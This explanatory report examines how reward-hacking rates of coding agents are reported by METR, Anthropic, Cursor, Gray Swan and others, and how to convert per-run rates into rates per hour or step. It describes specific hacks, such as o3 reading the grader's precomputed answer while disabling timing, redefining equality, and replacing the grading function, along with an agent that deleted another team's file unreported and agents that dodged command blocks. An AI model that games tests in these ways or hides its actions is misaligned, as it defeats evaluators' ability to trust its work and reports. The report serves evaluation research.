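# Normalizing the reported reward-hacking rates of coding agents by task length

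## How coding agents are tested and why run length matters

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work on its own. Given a written instruction, it reads and edits files, runs code, checks the result and tries again until it decides the work is finished. Developers and independent evaluators test agents on large collections of tasks, and on some tasks the agents cheat, for instance by altering the tests that check their work or by finding the answer key. Evaluators mostly report cheating as a percentage of attempts. This percentage doesn't account for the length of an attempt, which may be a few minutes or several days. To compare two such percentages, or to guess what an agent would do over a week of unattended work, readers first need to know what happens during an attempt and how evaluators measure its length.

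### Inside a run

A coding agent is built on a large language model, which by itself can only read and produce text. The *harness*, which many evaluators call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it tools such as a command line, returns the results, and limits time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A *step* is one turn of the agent, usually some reasoning followed by one action such as a command or a file edit. A *run*, or trajectory, is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the final submission.

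In one task from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In a run, the agent might list the files in one step, open two of them in the next, then write a first script, get an error message, fix the script, and so on. After the agent submits its work, a scoring program checks the output. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put this task at 56 minutes of human work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

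Some automatic scores are pass or fail. Others are numbers, such as the speed of the submitted code, which Kwa and colleagues convert to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new measurements, a current evaluation includes six independent runs of each task, or roughly 1,000 runs in all.

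### What counts as reward hacking

Passing a set of tests is a stand-in for what the person who set the task wants, which is working code. *Reward hacking*, or cheating in everyday language, means getting a high score by exploiting the tests, the scoring or the task setup instead of doing the task as intended. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the problem to such stand-ins, since none of them captures everything people want. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high numerical reward. A model earns no reward during an evaluation, but METR's June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* explains the behaviour as a habit that models acquired in training and carry over to tests that resemble that training.

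Three cases in that post involve o3, a model from OpenAI. In one, the task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring program works out the correct answer, runs the agent's kernel, compares the two results and measures the time taken. o3 submitted code that searched the scoring program's chain of function calls, found the correct answer that the program had already worked out, and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the scoring program recorded a correct answer in almost no time even though the code hadn't computed anything.

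In another submission, o3 tampered with the comparison rather than the answer. It returned an object with the right shape and data type to pass the basic checks, and redefined equality for that object so that the scoring program's comparison with the correct result always returned true.

In a task built on programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the grading function at runtime with a dummy that always reports success. It then submitted a trivial program for every problem and recorded perfect accuracy. The dummy failed at first because the scoring script required a different type of function, so o3 debugged it. A single hack can therefore take up several steps of a run, which matters when counting hacks per step.

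An honest bug is not a reward hack. An agent that misreads the conversion rules in the data task and submits a faulty script has failed at the task, even if the script passes the tests by luck. A surprising solution is also not a hack merely because it scores well. In one of METR's eight-hour tasks, the agent must write custom code for the graphics chip to achieve a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data. If an agent reached fiftyfold by arranging the calculation in an unexpected way, and the program still worked, it would have done what the task required. The score alone may not distinguish that result from o3's fake kernel. METR points out that a reviewer often needs specific domain knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a brittle hack.

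Asking the model whether its approach follows the user's intention helps only somewhat. After o3 planned the fake kernel, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

Some cases stay unclear even on careful reading. One task allows only a small set of operations from a programming library, and many runs used forbidden ones and scored very highly. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule to raise their score or had just forgotten it, so it set the task aside. In many runs of the contest task, the agent assumed that the answers were stored somewhere within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were none to read. METR counted those runs as reward hacking, while conceding that it is not clear they are cheating.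 Both decisions are defensible, and each affects the final percentage.

A year later, in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating more explicitly, as any behaviour that improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. This definition seems to cover a forbidden operation whatever the reason for it. The examples were also more elaborate. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

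People who attempt the same tasks almost never reward-hack. METR pays its human testers more for better scores, which gives them a reason to cheat, but when it published its 2025 post, it knew of one human case that resembled what the models do. Humans can cheat more easily by starting the clock late, and METR has caught this on rare occasions.

### Task length and the time horizon

*Task length* in this field usually means the time a skilled human needs for the task. To measure it, METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without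 human timings, they used researchers' estimates.

These task lengths are the hours a newcomer would need, since the testers get the same instructions as the agent and know nothing else about the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried out some of METR's internal software fixes as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, an "eight-hour task" could take someone who knows the project less than two hours.

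From the lengths and the pass rates METR calculates a *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve of this form for each agent:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h, the time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The fall is gradual enough that the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded half the time.

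A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take a person. METR says plainly that it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. The agent typically finishes a task several times faster than a person would, partly because it takes fewer actions. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup. A time horizon in human hours therefore doesn't give the agent's running time or its number of steps.

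A model with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. It considers a task long when it is one piece of work whose later parts depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

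### METR's test suites

Most of METR's published cheating figures come from two collections of tasks, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and RE-Bench. HCAST covers a broad range of work. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. One short task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute one is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. RE-Bench has seven difficult research-engineering tasks in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. The kernel task and the contest task both come from RE-Bench.

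RE-Bench and HCAST differ in more than task length. On RE-Bench, the agent can read the entire scoring function. METR found cheating far more common on RE-Bench than on HCAST. It suggests that a visible scoring function is easier to get around and may also prompt the model to consider cheating. It adds that the harder tasks or the different harness could be responsible for the higher rate.

The first time-horizon suite combined these tasks with 66 single-step tasks that each take a person one to 30 seconds. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the total from 170 tasks to 228. The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also changed or removed dozens of existing tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy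 to hack. An agent's measured cheating rate can therefore drop between versions simply because METR has closed some loopholes.

Models soon reached the top of the new suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

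The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new measurements of public models on November 20, 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. In one of the new tasks, models design evaluations, which METR's researchers then judge. This task has no scoring script for an agent to tamper with, but the agent could still try to impress the judges without doing good work, and a count of tampered tests would miss that.

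### Two agents

Suppose agent A cheats in 2% of its runs on ten-minute tasks, and agent B cheats in 10% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. Which agent cheats more readily?

B's share of cheating runs is five times A's, but B's runs last eight hours and A's last ten minutes. B therefore had 48 times as much work in which to cheat, so A looks worse for the amount of work done.

That reversal depends on measuring work in human time. Suppose A takes 20 steps on a ten-minute task, and B, which writes long stretches of code in a single step, takes 40 on an eight-hour task. B's runs are then only twice as long as A's in steps, and B again cheats at a higher rate per step. Or suppose the agent's only real opportunity to cheat comes at the end, when it hands in its work and could tamper with the scoring. It then has one chance per run, however long the run lasts, and the original comparison of 2% with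 10% is the right one.

The percentages also don't show how the cheating is distributed. B's 10% could mean that it cheats occasionally on every task, or that it cheats every time on one task in ten and never on the others. In the second case, a longer run on a task where B never cheats might add no cheating. A run with one hack also counts the same as a run with twenty, so B may have cheated far more often than its percentage suggests.

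If A worked on tasks like those in HCAST and B worked on tasks like those in RE-Bench, where the agent can see the scoring function, the difference between their rates may come mostly from the tasks and have little to do with run length or the agents. A might also cheat in 10% of its runs if it were given B's tasks.

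## What the published percentages count

Every published cheating rate divides the number of cases the evaluator treated as cheating by the number of runs, successes or tasks the evaluator looked at. Rates can be compared by task length only if both counts are defined the same way, because dividing by hours can't make a rate for all runs comparable to a rate for only the runs that passed.

The denominator can also be the number of models tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Because this figure is a share of models, a model that cheated once in a thousand runs would count the same as one that cheated in every run.

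### Shares of all runs

In its June 2025 post on o3, METR used the simplest denominator, all runs. o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench, which has eight-hour tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. These numbers come from an early version of a model that is now well over a year old, so they don't show how often current agents cheat.

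METR meant to count every run that contained an attempt to cheat, whether or not the attempt worked. On HCAST, it had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag suspicious passages in o3's output, and METR's staff then reviewed the flagged runs. On RE-Bench, the staff started with implausibly high scores and found cheating in three groups of tasks. METR then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more cases, since many attempts had failed to raise the score. It did not read every run on the other RE-Bench tasks, so it could have missed failed hacks there. The 30% figure therefore mostly counts attempts, though on some tasks it counts only those that succeeded.

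The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, also counts runs but combines them differently. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result. Faisal calls these percentages shares of scenarios, which can't be right for Astra because one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

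Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. Some scenarios must have several variants. If each had only one, there would be 125 runs, so a single run would count for 0.8% and every model's score would be a multiple of 0.8%, which 4.1% isn't. Even with more runs than that, Astra's score probably comes from a handful of cheating runs.

An average over scenarios gives each scenario the same weight, however many runs it has. METR's HCAST figure pools the runs instead. Suppose an agent makes 90 runs on a task where it never cheats and 10 runs on a task where it always does. Pooling the runs gives a cheating rate of 10%, and averaging the two tasks' rates gives 50%. A reader who compares a pooled rate with an averaged one could mistake the difference in method for a difference between agents.

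Gray Swan's numerator is also broader than a count of tampered tests. It includes runs where the agent reached a goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. Faisal describes a run that a check for tampered tests alone would have missed. The agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed, and finished without reporting the deletion.

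### Shares of apparent successes

An *apparent success* is a run that the automatic scoring marks as successful, whether or not the agent cheated. METR used apparent successes as the denominator for the best-known figure on long tasks, which comes from its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report in February and March 2026. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take humans over eight hours.

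It would be a mistake to read this as cheating in 16% of all runs on long tasks. That share depends on two more numbers:

r = s · c + (1 − s) · f

Here r is the share of all runs that involve cheating, s is the share of all runs that appear to succeed, c is the share of apparent successes that involve cheating, and f is the share of the remaining runs in which the agent tried to cheat but failed.

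METR's figure gives c, the share of apparently successful runs in which the agent cheated, as at least 16%. If 50 out of 100 runs appear to succeed, the agent cheated in at least eight of them, or 8% of all runs. If it also tried to cheat in 40% of the 50 failures, that adds 20 runs and brings the total to at least 28%. If only a fifth of runs appear to succeed, the minimum from apparent successes alone falls to 3.2%.

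The same example shows how cheating can distort a capability score. Of the 50 apparent successes, 42 were legitimate and eight involved cheating. An evaluator who counts those eight runs as failures gets a pass rate of 42%, while one who drops them from the data gets 42 out of 92, or 46%.

Cheating as a share of apparent successes can also rise with task length even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat on longer tasks. Suppose an agent tries to cheat in 10 of 100 runs and gets away with it in five, regardless of task length. If its 90 honest runs pass 80% of the time on short tasks, it has 72 honest successes, and cheating accounts for 5 of 77 apparent successes, or 6.5%. If the honest runs pass only 30% of the time on long tasks, it has 27 honest successes, and cheating accounts for 5 of 32, or 15.6%. That is almost the same as METR's 16%, even though the agent cheats equally often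 on short and long tasks. METR's agents may cheat more on long tasks, but we can't tell from the 16% figure alone.

The *Frontier Risk Report* also gives a much higher figure. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which the agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Some of the tasks could take a human weeks. The 80% covers all of one model's attempts on one benchmark, whether or not they succeeded, so it doesn't conflict with the minimum of 16%, which covers apparent successes on long tasks in general.

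Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published another share of successes in June 2026. According to Rogero, Cursor had an auditor model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to existing software. In 63% of the successful repairs, the auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. The denominator is the number of successful runs, so taking 63% of all 731 gives too high a count. If 70% of the runs had succeeded, for instance, the agent would have retrieved solutions in about 322 successful runs, or 44% of the total.

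### Shares of attempts at impossible tasks

Anthropic reports a different kind of rate in its system cards, the documents that describe a developer's tests of a new model. Some of its coding tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass. An agent can either admit that it can't solve the task or cheat, so a pass is evidence of a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate as 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to hack, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Both models are now several releases old.

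Since 37.5% appears for both models under different prompts, a rate quoted without its prompt is easy to misread. The sample may also be small. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition or a multiple of 40. With 40 attempts, 37.5% is 15 hacks and 45.0% is 18, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

On impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated at a rate of 13.3% without an instruction not to hack and 3.8% with it. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% without the instruction to 31.6% with it. The same model could therefore look better or worse than before depending on which of Anthropic's test sets a reader picks.

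None of these rates applies directly to ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. If 2% of an agent's tasks were impossible, and it cheated on 37.5% of those and never on the others, it would cheat on 0.75% of its tasks overall. Another agent with the same 37.5% rate might also cheat on difficult but solvable tasks, which would make its overall rate higher. The impossible-task rate measures how often an agent cheats when honest work can't succeed, but doesn't measure how often it faces such tasks.

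Impossible tasks also have no length to divide by, since no human can complete them. An evaluator could time how long people take to give up, or how long the agent works before it cheats, but neither time measures task length.

### The figures side by side

| Source and model | Result | Numerator | Denominator | Tasks and their length in human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | Runs with an attempted hack | All runs | One minute to 30 hours |
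| METR, o3 on RE-Bench | About 30% | Runs with an attempted hack; on some tasks, only successful ones | All runs | Eight hours |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | At least 16% | Apparent successes with cheating | Apparent successes | Over eight hours |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 on early MirrorCode | About 80% | Attempts with an attempted hack | All attempts | Recreating complex programs; can take weeks |
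| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | Successful repairs that used a known solution | Successful repairs among 731 runs | Repairs to existing software |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, or 20.0% with an instruction not to hack | Attempts with a hack | Attempts at impossible coding tasks | No human completion time exists |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Runs with cheating | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | Ordinary agent tasks |
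| Gray Swan, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | As above | As above | As above |
| Gray Swan, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | As above | As above | As above |

### Attempted and successful hacks

An agent's attempts at cheating can far outnumber its successes. BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. Rogero reports that in Anthropic's runs of it, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answer key twice and tried but failed to recover it in 16 other runs. A cheating rate for these runs could divide either the two successes or all 18 attempts by the total number of runs.

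Whether to count successful hacks or all attempts depends on the purpose. An evaluator correcting a benchmark score needs the number of successful hacks, since only those raised the score. Attempts are more informative for judging how an agent would behave in a different environment, because a hack that failed against one scoring script might work against another. Better defences can also reduce the number of successes while the agent keeps trying. Rogero notes that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub commands that gave access to answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

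METR also ran an experiment on o3 with an even earlier cut-off. It gave o3 the same optimisation task 20 times under each of several prompts and counted how often the model described a plan to cheat in its first output. With the original prompt, o3 did so in 80% of runs (16 of 20), according to the table that Rogero reproduces. It did so in 95% (19) when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and in 70% (14) when METR asked it not to reward hack.

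These percentages depend little on run length because each run contributes only its first output. They leave out cases where o3 started honestly, got stuck and then decided to cheat. METR also did not check in this experiment whether o3's plans to cheat succeeded. A count over complete runs could therefore be higher, because it would include later decisions to cheat, or lower, because o3 might drop a plan before acting on it.

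Even the 20 runs were not quite a random sample. OpenAI's system occasionally flagged a prompt as a violation of its usage policy, and METR ran it again. METR points out that reward hacking might have triggered some of the flags. If so, the discarded runs contained more cheating than the ones METR kept, and the published rates are too low.

Some percentages about cheating use the number of hacking episodes as the denominator. Rogero quotes a finding by Thaman, who wrote another reward-hacking benchmark, that 72% of hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. That figure could be the same whether a hundred episodes occurred in a hundred runs or in a million. It is useful to someone who wants to catch hacks by reading the reasoning, but it can't be converted into a rate of cheating.

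Summaries sometimes don't make clear which denominator they use. Rogero describes a study by the research group Transluce, which examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. According to Rogero, the study found high rates of both in the transcripts, "nearly 2% of which were flagrant or highly consequential". This could mean 2% of the transcripts or 2% of the bad behaviour. If a quarter of the transcripts contained bad behaviour, the rate of severe cases per transcript would be nearly 2% on the first reading but only about 0.5% on the second.

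### One attempt or several

Evaluators run the same task several times, and a user may also let an agent retry until something works. The chance of cheating at least once then grows with the number of attempts. If an agent cheats with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hack in k attempts is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Claude Fable 5.2 has a reward-hacking rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. The probability of no hack is therefore 0.959 in one attempt and 0.959⁵, or about 0.811, in five independent attempts. The chance of at least one hack in five attempts is 18.9%, a little less than five times 4.1%, because some sets of five would contain more than one hack.

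The calculation assumes that every attempt carries the same 4.1% risk. But Gray Swan's figure is an average, and an agent may cheat often in some scenarios and never in others. If 4.1% of scenarios always lead to cheating and the rest never do, the share of scenarios with at least one hack is still 4.1% after five attempts at each. If the agent instead cheats in 20.5% of attempts on a fifth of the scenarios and never on the rest, the average is also 4.1%, but the chance of at least one hack in five attempts at a random scenario is 13.6%. As long as repeated attempts at a scenario are independent, 18.9% is the highest chance that an average of 4.1% allows, and any variation in risk between scenarios lowers it.

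The 4.1% is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same score as Fable 5.2, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one hack would then be 5.9% to 33.4%.

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose an evaluator tries each task six times, as METR does in its current evaluations, and reports that an agent cheated at least once on 20% of tasks. If every attempt carried the same risk, the rate per attempt would be 1 − 0.8^(1/6), or about 3.7%. If instead the agent cheated every time on a fifth of the tasks, the rate per attempt would be 20%. A reader needs the results of the individual runs to tell these cases apart.

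### Answers leaked by the harness

In the cases so far, the agent did something wrong, but the harness can also expose the answer. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a public software project, and the harness gives it a copy whose version history already contains the fix. Many programmers would read that history to learn how the code developed. If the agent does the same and copies the fix it finds, the score no longer measures its ability to fix bugs. Whether the agent cheated depends on what the instructions allowed.

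Cursor counts the retrieval of known fixes as reward hacking. The agent's intentions hardly matter for measuring how far benchmark scores overstate coding ability, which is Cursor's purpose, but they are very important for predicting whether the agent would break rules in a week of unattended work. A 63% share of successes with retrieved solutions could include both runs in which the agent searched for the answer against instructions and runs in which it came across the answer during normal work.

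An agent may also know an answer without looking it up. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a small amount of leakage in its computational biology tasks. Models could score very highly by searching the literature or drawing on what they had learned in training, without doing the analysis the tasks were supposed to test. This made the scores too high for Anthropic's purpose, but a model that remembers an answer has not exploited anything.

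METR's contest task, where agents tried to read answers that didn't exist, is the opposite case. A count based on the agent's behaviour would include all of those runs, but one based on leaked answers would include none.

If an evaluator repairs the harness by removing the version history, agents can no longer find the answer there, either by accident or on purpose. Agents that were looking for it on purpose may search elsewhere, and whether the rate still includes them depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts.

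### Cheating events and score gaps

Some evaluators compare two scores instead of counting acts of cheating. Cursor ran agents on a standard harness and on a strict one. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting passed 91.16% of tasks on the standard harness and 82.03% on the strict one, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor concluded that the model's standard score there reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes.

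The gap between an agent's pass rates on the standard and strict harnesses can understate how often it cheats, because the agent may copy fixes it could have written itself. Suppose an agent passes 91 of 100 tasks on the standard harness, 50 of them by copying a known fix. On the strict harness, where it can't copy, it solves 41 of those 50 honestly and passes 82 tasks in all. The gap is nine points, although the agent copied 50 times. Another agent that copied only nine fixes, none of which it could have written, would show the same gap.

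This complicates Cursor's conclusion that reward hacking is far more common in newer models, to the extent that the conclusion relies on the gaps. A more capable agent can solve more of the tasks without help, which by itself shrinks its gap. A large gap in a capable model is therefore good evidence that it copies often, since it must have copied at least some fixes that it couldn't produce alone. But a small gap, such as Cursor generally found for OpenAI's GPT models, could mean either that a model rarely copies or that it mostly copies fixes it could have produced anyway.

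The *held-out gap*, a closely related measure, is the difference between an agent's pass rate on tests it can see and its pass rate on hidden tests of the same behaviour. Code that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected answers passes those tests and fails the hidden ones. But a genuine attempt at the task can also pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one if it doesn't handle an unusual input. An agent that writes a correct program and then edits the visible tests passes both sets, so its tampering produces no gap.

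*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, allows a direct comparison of hidden tests with two ways of finding individual hacks. It takes programming problems from an existing collection, LiveCodeBench, and puts them in an environment where the agent can easily cheat by hard-coding the answers to test cases or editing the test files. Besides running hidden tests, Gabor and colleagues check for edits to the test files and have a language model judge each solution. They found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

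A gap between two pass rates can show how much of a benchmark score comes from cheating, which a count of hacks alone can't. But the gap isn't tied to any particular run or step, so to get a rate per hour or per step, an evaluator would have to go back to the runs and find the hacks.

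## Turning a per-run rate into a rate per hour or per step

The *per-run rate* is the share of runs that contain at least one reward hack. Longer runs have more *exposure*, the total amount of work over which hacks could occur and be counted, so comparing runs of different lengths requires a rate per unit of exposure. Dividing the per-run rate by the run length works when the per-run rate is low, but badly understates hacking when it is high, because a run counts only once, however many hacks it contains. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, has a formula that avoids this problem.

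### The formulas

The *hazard* is the chance of a first hack in the next small unit of exposure, given none so far in the run. Suppose it is the same at every step, and call it h. The formula for repeated attempts then works for steps too. The agent gets through a run of n steps without cheating with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance p of at least one hack in the run is

p = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Solving for h turns a per-run rate into a rate per step:

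h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

For a rate per hour, cut each hour into m short intervals with a chance λ/m of a first hack in each. A run of T hours has mT intervals, and the chance of no hack in any of them is (1 − λ/m)^(mT). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Hence

p = 1 − e^(−λT)

λ = −ln(1 − p)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm and λ is the hazard per hour.

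Suppose an agent reward-hacks in 10% of its runs, and every run lasts four hours and takes 100 steps. Then λ = −ln(0.9)/4 = 0.0263 per hour, and h = 1 − 0.9^(1/100) = 0.00105 per step. If the agent kept working, its first hack would come after 38 hours on average, or about 950 steps. The two rates agree, since the agent takes 25 steps an hour and 25 times 0.00105 is 0.0263. The hours can be human time or running time, as long as the evaluator uses the same unit throughout.

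The hazard λ can be greater than 1 because it is a rate, not a probability like h. An agent that cheats in 95% of one-hour runs has a hazard of 3.0 per hour, so its first hack comes after 20 minutes on average.

### When simple division is close enough

In the example, dividing 10% by four hours gives 0.025 per hour, about 5% too low. This calculation counts the hours after a run's first hack as exposure, even though the run can't have another first hack. With a constant hazard, the average time until the first hack or the end of the run is 3.8 hours, and dividing 10% by 3.8 hours gives the correct rate of 0.0263 per hour.

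The error grows with the per-run rate. For four-hour runs:

| Per-run rate | Rate divided by four hours | Hazard per hour from the formula | Simple division is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.026 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.075 | 0.089 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.173 | 28% |
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.402 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.238 | 0.749 | 68% |

As a rule of thumb, the error is about half the per-run rate when that rate is low. When the rate is below 10%, the error is usually much smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of runs.

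High rates also distort comparisons between models. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, tested seven agents. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 76.1%, or 3.7 times as high. But if the two models' runs were equally long, Claude Opus 4.6's hazard would be 6.1 times Kimi K2.5's.

The formula gives no finite hazard when the per-run rate is 100%, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This happened with o3 on the RE-Bench task where METR found cheating in every run. Such a result supports only a lower limit on the hazard. If METR had made 20 runs of eight hours, for instance, a per-run rate below 86% would have produced cheating in all 20 less than 5% of the time, so the hazard would be at least 0.25 per hour.

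### What the conversion assumes

The formulas assume a *constant hazard*, the same at every point of a run and for every task length. Suppose the agent with the 10% rate does all its cheating in the first hour. The formula still gives 0.0263 per hour, which is a fair average for four-hour runs but wrong for other lengths. It predicts cheating in 2.6% of one-hour runs, but the true figure would be 10%. The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games and often needed several before they found and used the hack.

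The hazard can also differ between tasks of the same length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Gray Swan's results for an AI model, Beam, on hacking exercises in which the model must stay within an authorised scope. Beam stayed within scope in all five episodes when it could solve the exercise that way, but left it in four of five when it could only succeed by leaving. If both versions carried the same risk, all four escapes would fall in the second version only about 2% of the time. Whether the exercise could be solved within scope seems to have made the difference, so a single hazard estimated from both versions would misstate the risk in each.

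The evaluator must also know how long each run was. o3's 0.7% on HCAST covers tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. If all the runs had been on one-minute tasks, the hazard would be 0.42 per human hour. If all had been on 30-hour tasks, it would be 0.00023, a difference of a factor of 1,800.

Cheating can also change the running time. An agent that finds the answer key may submit its work within minutes, while an honest run on the same task continues for hours. If a hack ends the run, the recorded lengths of the cheating runs are the times at which the agent cheated, and the evaluator should divide the number of cheating runs by the total recorded time across all runs. Putting the average recorded time into the logarithmic formula would correct twice for the same effect, which would double the estimated hazard at a per-run rate of 80%.

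The formulas also assume that the evaluator detected every hack. If the 10% came from a monitor that misses half of all cheating runs, the true per-run rate is 20% and the hazard is 0.056 per hour, slightly more than double the first estimate. False alarms make the estimate too high.

Finally, the runs should be independent. If they aren't, the estimate may still be right on average, but it is less certain than the number of runs suggests. Repeated runs of the same task tend to end alike. Zhao (2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Those outcomes were successes and failures, but cheating could cluster the same way, as it did when o3 cheated in every run on one task.

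Even if all of this holds, λ is a rate of first hacks, so multiplying it by the hours worked doesn't give the total number of hacks. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of reward hacking on agent benchmarks, found 419 episodes of hacking in 314 of 456 runs (69%). Only 80 runs had more than one episode. If the runs had been equally long and the agents had kept hacking at the same constant rate after the first hack, about 148 would have. The number may be lower because an agent with a working hack has little reason to look for another, or because it submits its work soon afterwards. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, by contrast, models that had hacked once were much more likely to hack again, and they could reuse what they had found in each new game.

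### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) provides this field's precedent for a constant hazard, in a model of task failure. Using success rates measured by Kwa and colleagues, Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. METR's time horizon becomes a half-life, equal to ln 2 divided by the hazard. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

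Ord explains this by treating a task as many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task. If the hazard is constant, the chance of success doesn't depend on how the work is divided, so completing an hour-long task is as likely as completing six ten-minute tasks in a row.

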